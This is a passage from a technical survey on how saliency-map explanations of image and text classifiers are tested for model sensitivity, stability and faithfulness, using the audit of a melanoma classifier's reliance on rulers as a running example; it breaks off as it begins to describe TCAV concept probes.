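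$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the saliency map of picture $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. If a method ignores the model, the difference between $S(x;M_t)$ and $S(x;M')$ is zero for every task. If the difference is close to zero only when the picture contains a single object, the method may be sound.

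They then built tasks that an untrained network could not solve by accident. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Its guided backpropagation map of an intact digit differed clearly from the untrained network's map. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the shape and a second to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In the last task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always followed the photograph from one group of classes. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy. Both methods gave positive scores only to the espresso for this network, but scored both halves for the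 untrained one.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps are independent of the model. They are weaker evidence that the method works well in practice, because Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps from example pictures and tested only two methods. But their design suits a shortcut audit well, because a mole beside a ruler is a picture with two objects, like a digit beside a circle. A developer could train one network on data in which rulers predict melanoma and another on data in which they do not, then check whether the method gives different maps of the same photograph. This is much closer to the auditor's question than comparing a trained network with one that has random weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that, with suitable tasks, the randomisation test may be too weak to separate methods, since both of the methods they tested passed.

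Binder and colleagues found a flaw in the scoring. For each patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies two terms. One compares the mean scores of the patches. The other measures how far their scores rise and fall together:

$$s=\frac{k+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here cov is the covariance between the two patches, var is the variance of the scores within one patch, and $k$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity $s$ shrinks to $k/(k+\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B))$, which is close to zero when the scores vary a lot. Low similarity after randomisation counts as a pass, so pure noise gets nearly the best possible result while explaining nothing. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics much like noise, which may account for part of their success on this test. Binder and colleagues conclude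 that the test cannot separate a map's response to the model from the amount of noise in the map, and that nobody should use it to rank methods.

Their other objection concerns randomising from the top. Partway through the cascade, the network is a composition

$$f(x)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ is the lower part, still trained, and $g$ is the upper part with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map has to give that pixel a low score both before and after. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth and drew maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which hands the output score back through the layers in shares. A lake surface and a lawn stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick stayed relevant or counted against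 the class. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising a layer may change the output only modestly. When the researchers did this to ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should have stayed similar, and the test would have marked it down for doing so.

They also report that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that blurs out regions and records the effect on the output (the next section covers such tests). Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomization check most clearly, therefore does well on another standard check. The argument about trained lower layers cannot explain the whole failure, because Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade down to the bottom layer, leaving no trained weights, and the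 guided backpropagation maps still didn't change. The objection about single-object pictures or the edge-detector explanation could still explain that result. A failure on ordinary photographs is reason enough to distrust a method's outlines, but a pass is only weak evidence for trusting them, since noise would pass too.

### How the similarity measure can mislead

Newer work often randomises all the weights at once, which avoids the problem of lower layers keeping their trained weights. The similarity measure still matters a great deal, as Angelakis (2026) found in *qZACH-ViT* using a small vision transformer for medical images. The network divides each image into 196 patches and gives every patch an evidence score for each class. The logit is an average of those scores, so the network produces its own map without gradients. The study compared maps from this built-in method and five others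 before and after full randomisation, using four images from each of seven datasets.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
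| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The two rollout methods trace how information passes between patches inside the transformer. *Cosine similarity* is 1 when two maps are proportional to each other. By that measure, the built-in map barely changed when the network lost everything it had learned, but its most important patches were almost entirely different. The top 10% is about 20 patches, and an overlap of 0.109 means that about two of them were the same, as expected by chance (0.10).

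The contradiction arises because the built-in map has no negative scores and is fairly flat. If the scores in two unrelated maps vary around their average by a fraction $v$ of that average, the expected cosine is about

$$\frac{1}{1+v^2}$$

If the patch values in two unrelated maps typically differ from the average by a fifth ($v=0.2$), the maps will have a cosine of about 0.96, so a cosine of 0.963 could come from unrelated maps. Signed maps have this problem less because positive and negative products cancel.

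The choice of measure can reverse the order of the methods. Integrated gradients responded most to randomisation when judged by cosine, and RISE hardly responded. But RISE kept no more of its top patches than chance would, while integrated gradients kept more than twice as many. Angelakis singles out integrated gradients as the method most clearly sensitive to the weights, but only attention rollout had a higher overlap of top patches. With 28 images, the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Even so, any similarity score needs to be reported with its chance level, which for cosine can be very close to 1 when the maps are smooth.

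### Measuring stability

The second requirement also needs a number. A common approach is to look for the largest change in the map relative to the size of a small change in the input:

$$L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert S(x')-S(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is any slightly altered copy within distance $r$, and $S$ is the map. The bars denote the overall size of a difference. A low $L$ means a stable map. A program can try only some of the altered copies, so the computed value may be too low. $L$ also depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies $L$ by ten without changing how the map looks. Comparing methods therefore makes sense only after rescaling their maps in the same way.

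For an audit, the network's output must also stay practically the same. Otherwise, a change in the map may accurately reflect a change in its computation.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports one such score, max-sensitivity, for a VGG16 network. Lower scores mean steadier maps. Integrated gradients scored 1.069, and guided backpropagation scored 0.375 or 0.571, depending on the layer. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 2.656 at one layer and 5.508 at another. The paper also promotes its own methods, the best of which scored 0.282. Among the older methods, guided backpropagation was one of the steadiest, although it failed the randomisation tests most clearly. A method that mostly redraws the edges of a photograph would be steady, because faint noise hardly moves the edges.

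Angelakis added faint random noise to the images and compared the maps by cosine similarity. The built-in map scored 0.995, but it still scored 0.963 after the whole network was randomised. For RISE the two figures were 1.000 and 0.999, so cosine similarity barely distinguishes faint noise from the loss of all learning. For integrated gradients they were 0.990 and 0.628, a gap that is much more useful to an auditor because it shows that the map stays stable under noise and changes with the model. Random scores, included as a negative control, got 1.000 for stability under noise.

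### A shift in the input that changes nothing

Some changes to how a model and its inputs are represented are designed to leave its outputs the same. For example, the model $f(x)=2x$ takes a single pixel as input and outputs 6 when the pixel's value is 3. A second developer stores pixel values with 10 added and corrects for this inside the model, which becomes $g(u)=2u-20$. The same pixel now enters as 13, and the output is still 6. The two models give the same output for every possible pixel, so no test of outputs could distinguish them.

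Gradient times input gives $3\times 2=6$ for the first model and $13\times 2=26$ for the second, while the plain gradient is 2 for both. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives 6 and 26. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output between the baseline and the input, and the second model's output rises from $g(0)=-20$ to 6. If the second developer moves the baseline to 10, which corresponds to zero in the first model's input, the score returns to 6.

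The shift can also change how the pixels rank. Suppose the first pixel has a neighbour with a value of 1 and a gradient of 5. The shift raises the first pixel's score from 6 to 26 and the neighbour's from 5 to 55, so the neighbour now ranks higher. On a photograph, this could move the brightest part of the map from the mole to the ruler, even though both devices give every patient the same result.

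*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019), is the usual reference for this problem, and Angelakis cites it for the finding that explanations may violate input invariance. The problem can arise in ordinary practice because developers routinely rescale pixel values before giving them to a network, and two teams may choose scales with different zeros. Nobody can reproduce a gradient-times-input map from an audit report that gives the method but leaves out the preprocessing.

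### Curvature and smoothing

An imperceptible change to an image can also alter its saliency map greatly while the prediction stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite early demonstrations by Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), and by Kindermans and colleagues. Angelakis cites 2019 work by Dombrowski and colleagues. Gradient maps can change this much because they show the slope of the network's output, which can change sharply while the output itself barely changes.

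*Curvature* measures how fast the slope changes. For a small change $\delta$ in the image,

$$\nabla z(x+\delta)\approx\nabla z(x)+H\delta$$

where $z$ is the logit, $\nabla z$ is its gradient and $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which holds the curvature. If $H$ has large entries, a tiny $\delta$ can alter the gradient considerably. Consider a melanoma logit that depends on two pixels:

$$z=2x_1+0.05\sin(100\,x_2)$$

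The logit depends mostly on the first pixel. The second pixel contributes an oscillating term that adds or subtracts at most 0.05, but its gradient is $5\cos(100\,x_2)$, which varies between 5 and −5, while the gradient for the first pixel is always 2. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the second pixel therefore has the higher score, 5 against 2. Raising $x_2$ by 0.0157, about four steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels, reduces its gradient to 0, so the first pixel then has the higher score. If the benign logit is 0, the same change raises the probability of melanoma from 0.881 to 0.886.

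SmoothGrad removes most of the ripple. With a noise level of 0.15, its noisy copies spread over several full waves, so positive and negative slopes cancel. The average is very close to 0 for the second pixel and exactly 2 for the first, both before and after the faint change. With only 50 copies, the cancellation is imperfect, and the second pixel would typically score about half a point above or below 0.

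The output of a ReLU network has corners instead of smooth curves. The curvature is zero between corners, and the slope jumps at each one. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from the previous section has a corner at 1. Its gradient is 1 at $x=0.99$ and 0 at $x=1.01$, although the output differs by only 0.01. The stability ratio for these two inputs is $1/0.02=50$, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach the corner from opposite sides. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.15 gives gradients of 0.53 and 0.47, which reduces the ratio to about 2.7. A deep network has many corners, so a photograph is usually close to one.

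An auditor can also round off the corners by replacing each ReLU with a softened version, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta u})$, whose curvature never exceeds $\beta/4$. A smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder corner and a steadier map. However, the map then describes the softened network, so the auditor has to check that this network still makes the same predictions as the device. SmoothGrad does not change the network, but it describes the network's average behaviour on noisy photographs unlike those a clinic would take. Enough noise to steady the map may also blur away a thin ruler mark that the classifier responds to.

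A smoothed map can still be sensitive to the model. SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in Adebayo and colleagues' label test, and in the two-pixel example, the averaged score for the first pixel would change whenever that pixel's weight changed.

### Routine edits to text

Most instability in an audit would come from ordinary variation, such as a typing error or a slightly different photograph. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of such variation, which used text, in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They ran 64,800 comparisons at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. They took 200 texts from each of three public datasets, two of film reviews and one of news stories. They then applied 18 kinds and strengths of edit to each text and ran six models on the results.

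To explain an answer without using gradients, the program deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. The top word is the one whose deletion lowers confidence the most. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which an edit changes the top word. Of the six models, BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which are fairly small networks with a layer that outputs a class. The other four are decoders, which are large language models that generate text and here generate the name of a class.

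The top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders and in 12.5% for the decoders. When the researchers kept only cases where the predicted label stayed the same, the encoders' rates barely changed (47.1% and 46.5%). The encoders almost never changed their labels (99% and 100% consistency), so an auditor who checked only predictions would have found them very robust, even though the top word changed in nearly half of cases. Zhang and colleagues say this happened in their own screening systems, where auditors flagged the explanations because correcting a typo significantly altered the reason for a risk flag. They give no figures for this.

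The overall flip rate combines very different edits, though. Deleting words produced a flip rate of 83.4% for encoders and 19.8% for decoders, and shuffling words produced 69.2% and 22.1%. Deleting a word can remove evidence, in which case a new top word may be correct. Substituting synonyms and translating into German and back are meant to keep the meaning, and their flip rates were between 2% and 3% for both families. These edits come closest to leaving everything relevant unchanged, and both families did well on them.

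The decoders' advantage is also hard to interpret. The encoders have 110 to 125 million parameters and the decoders 7 to 70 billion, so the comparison does not separate the effect of design from that of size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Within the decoders, the flip rate fell from about 15% at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 8.3% at 70 billion. Tie-breaking could also make the decoders look more stable. When several words tie for first place, the program picks one by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. A very confident model whose probability hardly changes whichever word is missing would produce many near-ties, so the rule could account for some of its apparent stability. Filtering for unchanged labels does not rule this out. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an explanation can be stable and still consistently misleading.

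### Pruned and converted models

Manufacturers often shrink a network before putting it on a device. *Pruning* deletes the weights with the smallest values, and the developer usually retrains the rest. If the audit covered only the full network, its maps may not apply to the smaller one.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. Accuracy was 84.15% for the full network and 83.99% with 70% of the weights removed, but the explanations changed more. Saliency maps concentrated on fewer pixels, most strongly at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and about 20% for integrated gradients. Background noise began to return to the example maps at 50% to 70%. The visual patterns that mattered most for the class "parachute" were mainly coloured canopies against the sky in the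 full network. From 30% pruning onwards, they increasingly mixed with unrelated textures and water scenes, and at 70% most of the patterns after the first were mixed or irrelevant.

Some of this variation may come from changes in the network rather than instability of the maps. After each round of pruning, the researchers reset the surviving weights to their values from before training and trained them again. This produced a different network with about the same accuracy, which may well use different evidence. If so, a faithful map should change too. The study measured how concentrated and how faithful each network's maps were, but not how closely they matched the full network's maps of the same photographs, so we can't tell from it how often an auditor's finding would have carried over. Suwal and colleagues cite a more worrying result from Tan (2024), in which pruning without retraining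 could make the explanations collapse while the predictions stayed stable.

Some compression leaves both the predictions and the maps almost unchanged. Angelakis converted 210 trained networks so that their main multiplications used 8-bit integers, without retraining them. The predicted label changed in 240 of 964,920 comparisons. Across 3,600 pairs of built-in maps, the patch rankings correlated at 0.994 and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 96.9%. Full randomisation reduced that overlap to 10.9%, which shows that the score falls when a network loses what it learned. The result covers one small architecture and its own built-in maps, so a manufacturer who relies on gradient maps would need to repeat the comparison on the version it ships.

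## Whether maps mark the evidence the model uses

A map can pass the randomisation and stability tests and still mark the wrong pixels. Checking a map directly would require knowing which pixels the network used, which is what the map is meant to show. Tests of faithfulness therefore rely on substitutes for that knowledge, and each substitute can fail in a different way.

### Deletion and insertion

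In the *deletion* test, researchers rank an image's pixels or patches by saliency score, replace the highest-scoring ones with a filler such as grey, and record the classifier's probability for the class the map explains. They repeat this until none of the original image is left. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly. The *insertion* test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. Researchers also run deletion from the bottom of the ranking, in which case the probability should stay high for a long time if the map is good.

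The area under the resulting curve gives a single score. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, use a close relative, the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big)\right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $f$ is the probability of the class the network originally chose, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets denote an average over the test images. If the first removal cuts the melanoma probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and the second cuts it to 0.3, the score for that photograph is (0.3 + 0.6)/3, or 0.3.

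The main weakness of this test is the filler that replaces the removed pixels. A photograph full of grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may change its answer because of the squares. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

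Deletion tests can also misjudge features when either one is enough to produce the model's output. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a model that computes an OR of two inputs. Suppose a classifier outputs "melanoma" if it finds either ink or a ruler, and a photograph contains both. Removing the ruler first doesn't change the output, so the test attributes nothing to the ruler. Removing the ink next lowers the score, and the test attributes the whole drop to the ink.

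### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a map for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so that the network is used to the filler, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. They rate a map higher when accuracy falls further. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector.

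On all three datasets and at every level of removal, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants did far better than random, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) lists more than a dozen later studies that adopted or extended the test.

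An auditor should not use these results to judge maps of a particular device, because the retrained networks differ from the one in the device. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a device relies entirely on rulers and a faithful map marks them. ROAR removes every ruler, and the new network learns to use the moles instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, in which case the faithful map gets a bad score. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection using an example with two interchangeable features.

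The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to defend ROAR has this problem too. Each data point has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $\mathbf{a}$ is nonzero only for the first four features. The term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ is a disturbance that all 16 features share, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is noise. As the worst possible explanation, the researchers ranked the 12 features without $z$ as most important. Deleting these features without retraining soon reduced accuracy, which the researchers count as an error of the deletion test. But a linear model can use those 12 features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. If the model did so, the deletion test correctly showed that it was using them. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were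 gone, which correctly reflects that only the other four contain $z$.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. The experiments, including a variant that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, needed 540 modified datasets and five networks for each, or 2,700 training runs. An outside auditor without the training data could not run ROAR.

### ROAD: a less conspicuous filler

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further fault in ROAR. The shape of the removed region can give away the class. If a task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map removes the object, and the retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole. The researchers write this as

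$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

where $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask of removed pixels, $x'$ is the image after filling, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. Only the first term on the right comes from the pixels that remain. The second comes from the mask, and the third cancels it only if the network cannot work out the mask from the filled image. With a uniform grey filler it easily can.

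The masks themselves leaked a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes using only the masks, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

The ROAD test ("remove and debias") estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. Eight attribution methods were ranked twice, once by deleting the pixels they marked as most important first and once by deleting the least important first. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.01 with the old way of filling in pixels and 0.58 with ROAD's. ROAD does not retrain the classifier,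 and evaluating one method took about 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

The new filler also changed how the methods ranked. Among four variants of integrated gradients, the one smoothed with SmoothGrad came last under ROAR's filler when the researchers deleted pixels starting with the highest-ranked, but came first when they started with the lowest-ranked. With neighbour-based filling, it came first in both orders. Hooker and colleagues used larger photographs, so this does not directly overturn their results, but their finding that common gradient methods are worse than guessing can no longer be safely cited as a fact about those methods.

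ROAD also has limits. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD's method of filling in removed pixels works only for images, so it can't be used for loan applications. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, with a correlation of 0.89 in CIFAR-10. If a map's top pixels are scattered, interpolation restores most of the removed information, but it restores less if they form a compact blob. Grad-CAM's smooth maps could therefore score better even if they are no more faithful.

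Current papers tend to use ROAD alongside the older tests, not in place of them. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) uses them together to compare nine methods on satellite images of burn scars, and cautions that ROAD reduces the effects of unnatural inputs but does not eliminate them. The paper's own method ranked first in both removal orders.

### How far to trust the scores

Tomsett and colleagues asked whether the tests would give the same answer twice. They borrowed statistics from psychological testing, treating each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods. Agreement between raters is measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

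$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image ranks the methods identically, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the highest alpha for any version of the tests was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, an easy method to place. A method that wins on average may therefore give a poor map for the one patient whose diagnosis is in dispute.

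Which method ranked first depended on the colour used to replace deleted pixels. When the researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input ranked first with the average colour and SHAP with random colours. Deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first reversed the order, and the edge detector, which does not use the network, ranked in the top two. It gives its lowest scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information. Another measure, the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of changing that pixel alone, agreed only weakly with the results of deleting the highest-scoring pixels first, at 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the method.

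Tomsett and colleagues got all of these results from one small network, and they present them as an illustration of what can go wrong. Their work predates ROAD, which fixed part of the disagreement between removal orders. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) addresses the same problem with a benchmark that ranks methods across many settings, so that one convenient choice of setting cannot decide the result.

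### The breast-MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested these choices on a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. A pretrained vision transformer, DINOv3, encodes each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. The dataset had 1,022 scans, with 116 of them in the test set. The classifier got only 57% of test scans right, but it separated malignant scans from the rest fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

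The researchers compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use the weights that determine how the transformer mixes information between patches, so they give the same map whichever class the auditor asks about. The other five, including Grad-CAM, use the gradient of a particular class. The deletion test removed 5% of the patches at a time in four ways. Two replaced the patches with black or white, set at 10 standard deviations below or above the mean, far outside the range of real scans. The third used the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, *attention masking*, used no filler and instead excluded the patches from the transformer's computation.

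The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of the class-specific methods, with lower values better.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
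| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

No method clearly beat random removal with the black filler, apparently because black patches ruin the prediction wherever they fall. With attention masking, every method in the table beat random removal, the best two by a wide margin. An auditor who used only black patches might have rejected all of these methods.

Poolpol and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout led under all four replacements. Their order varied, but their 95% confidence intervals overlapped every time. The same two methods led on insertion, where Grad-CAM was slightly ahead (0.637 to 0.621, higher being better), and on the first 30% of deletions, where rollout was slightly ahead (0.110 to 0.117, lower being better). The replacement had its largest effect on whether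 a method appeared to beat chance. Small gaps in the middle of the ranking deserve little weight, because the paper gives two different scores under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445, for a fifth class-specific method, GMAR.

Whether a map is tied to a class mattered more, and accounted for much of the gradient methods' lead. To compare these methods fairly with those whose maps aren't tied to a class, the researchers averaged each gradient method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Gradient attention rollout's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with plain last-layer attention at 0.407.

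The study did not vary the size of the removed patches, and it did not compare curves that track the probability of the predicted class with curves that track the probability of the correct class. The researchers say both choices can affect the outcome. The choice of class could matter a good deal here, since the network misclassified 43% of the scans.

They recommend using attention masking for transformers, comparing class-specific and class-agnostic maps separately, and testing maps numerically before anyone interprets them clinically. Attention masking is not available for a convolutional network such as the melanoma device's, where filling in removed pixels as ROAD does is probably the nearest substitute.

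### Agreement with a region drawn by a person

Many studies skip removal and instead check whether the map overlaps a region that an expert has outlined. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness. If a melanoma classifier relies only on the ruler, a faithful map scores zero because it misses the outlined mole, while a procedure that always outlines the mole gets a perfect score. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the resulting confirmation bias, in which people accept a map because it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. In the breast-MRI study, most class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant scans, yet the methods' deletion scores differed widely.

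Overlap remains popular because it is easy to compute, and it is the measure behind the latest evidence on model size. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained or fine-tuned 11 networks with 7 to 303 million parameters. They used chest X-rays of COVID-19, chest X-rays of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) and photographs of pets, and drew maps with five methods. One of their two measures is relevance rank accuracy:

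$$\mathrm{RRA}=\frac{|P_K\cap GT|}{|GT|}$$

Here $GT$ is the set of pixels inside the outlined region, $K$ is the number of pixels in $GT$, and $P_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the map.

Larger networks did not give better-localised maps. Of 90 comparisons within families of networks, 48 showed no significant difference, and the largest network came first in only 11. In the other 31, a smaller network matched or beat it, usually by a small margin. A manufacturer therefore has no reason to expect a bigger network of this kind to produce maps that doctors find more convincing. Overlap cannot show whether its maps would be more faithful.

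The pneumothorax networks classified reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.87, but their maps' RRA ranged from 0.009 to 0.033. A random map would be expected to score about the region's average share of the image, 1.4%, so these maps did roughly as well as chance. Cedro and Chlebus consider this consistent with networks that rely on something other than the trapped air, but they also warn that small regions lower the scores. Resolution alone could account for some of the low scores, because the average region covers 709 pixels and one cell of a typical 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid covers 1,024. An auditor can't tell from such a score whether the network used a shortcut or the map failed to mark the evidence the network used.

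Scores on the other datasets also need to be compared with chance. COVID-19 regions covered 18.1% of the image on average, and the scores ran from 0.195 to 0.377. Pets covered 29.7%, and the scores ran from 0.293 to 0.458. Some maps of networks with nearly perfect accuracy were therefore little better than random at finding the pet.

### Planting the evidence

The remaining option is to plant a feature in the data that the network must use to classify correctly. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) was an early attempt, and it found some methods more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could have done well on such data without the planted feature, so nobody could be sure which features a correct map should highlight.

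Their own procedure closes that gap by damaging the labels first. For two classes, it keeps each label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. At $r=0.5$ the labels are random, and nothing in the original pictures can predict them. The procedure then adds an artefact, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label is positive. A network that still classifies new pictures well must be using the artefact. The right map should put nearly all its score there:

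$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the region that the artefact can change.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species, using watermarks, blurring, noise and changes of brightness or hue as artefacts. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five saliency methods tested (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its score on the artefact region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its score on the artefact region when that region covered 40% of the picture. A random map would place 40% there.

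Two of the failures matter for audits that look for shortcuts. The maps often found a watermark when it was present but did worse when the model was relying on its absence. A skin classifier that has learned to associate coloured patches with benign moles may call a mole malignant partly because there is no patch, and a map could easily miss that. SHAP also got worse at finding watermarks as they became less visible, and auditors need the most help with the ones that people overlook.

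These networks are extreme cases because the artefact was the only evidence they could use, while a real device probably combines a shortcut with genuine signs of disease. Zhou and colleagues also tried values of $r$ above 0.5, where the original picture helps too. The score then has no single correct division, only a range consistent with the Shapley method. SHAP is based on that method, yet its scores followed the expected trend only for watermarks. The assumption that all the evidence lies inside the artefact region is safer for a watermark than for a change of brightness. A network may detect a change of brightness by contrast with the surrounding pixels, so a faithful map could give those pixels some of the score.

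Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before interpreting the real model: train networks that must use a known feature, then check that the chosen method highlights it. For the melanoma device, developers would shuffle the labels of some skin photographs, add rulers to one class, train a network on them and check whether the maps mark the rulers. If a method misses the rulers even when the network has nothing else to use, the absence of rulers from the device's maps gives an auditor little reason to clear it.

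## How concept probes and TCAV scores are computed, and how much they vary

An auditor who suspects that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers can test for this with a concept probe, without depending on a saliency map to mark them. The auditor collects photographs that show rulers, finds how the network's activations on them differ from its activations on other photographs, and measures how the melanoma logit responds to that difference. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard procedure, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). TCAV doesn't require retraining the model, and it can test concepts that the developers never labelled.

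### From example photographs to a concept vector

The auditor needs two sets of pictures: concept examples, such as skin photographs with rulers, and random examples for comparison. Concept examples are usually scarcer. Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine for one of their tests. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives an average of about 50 per concept for Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concepts.

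The auditor runs both sets through the network and records each photograph's activation at one chosen layer. In a convolutional network, the auditor flattens the activation's grids into one list. A layer with 256 filters and 14-by-14 grids gives 50,176 numbers per photograph.

A linear probe then learns to separate the two sets. In its logistic-regression form, it estimates the probability that an activation $a$ comes from a concept example:

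$$p(\text{concept}\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot a)}}$$

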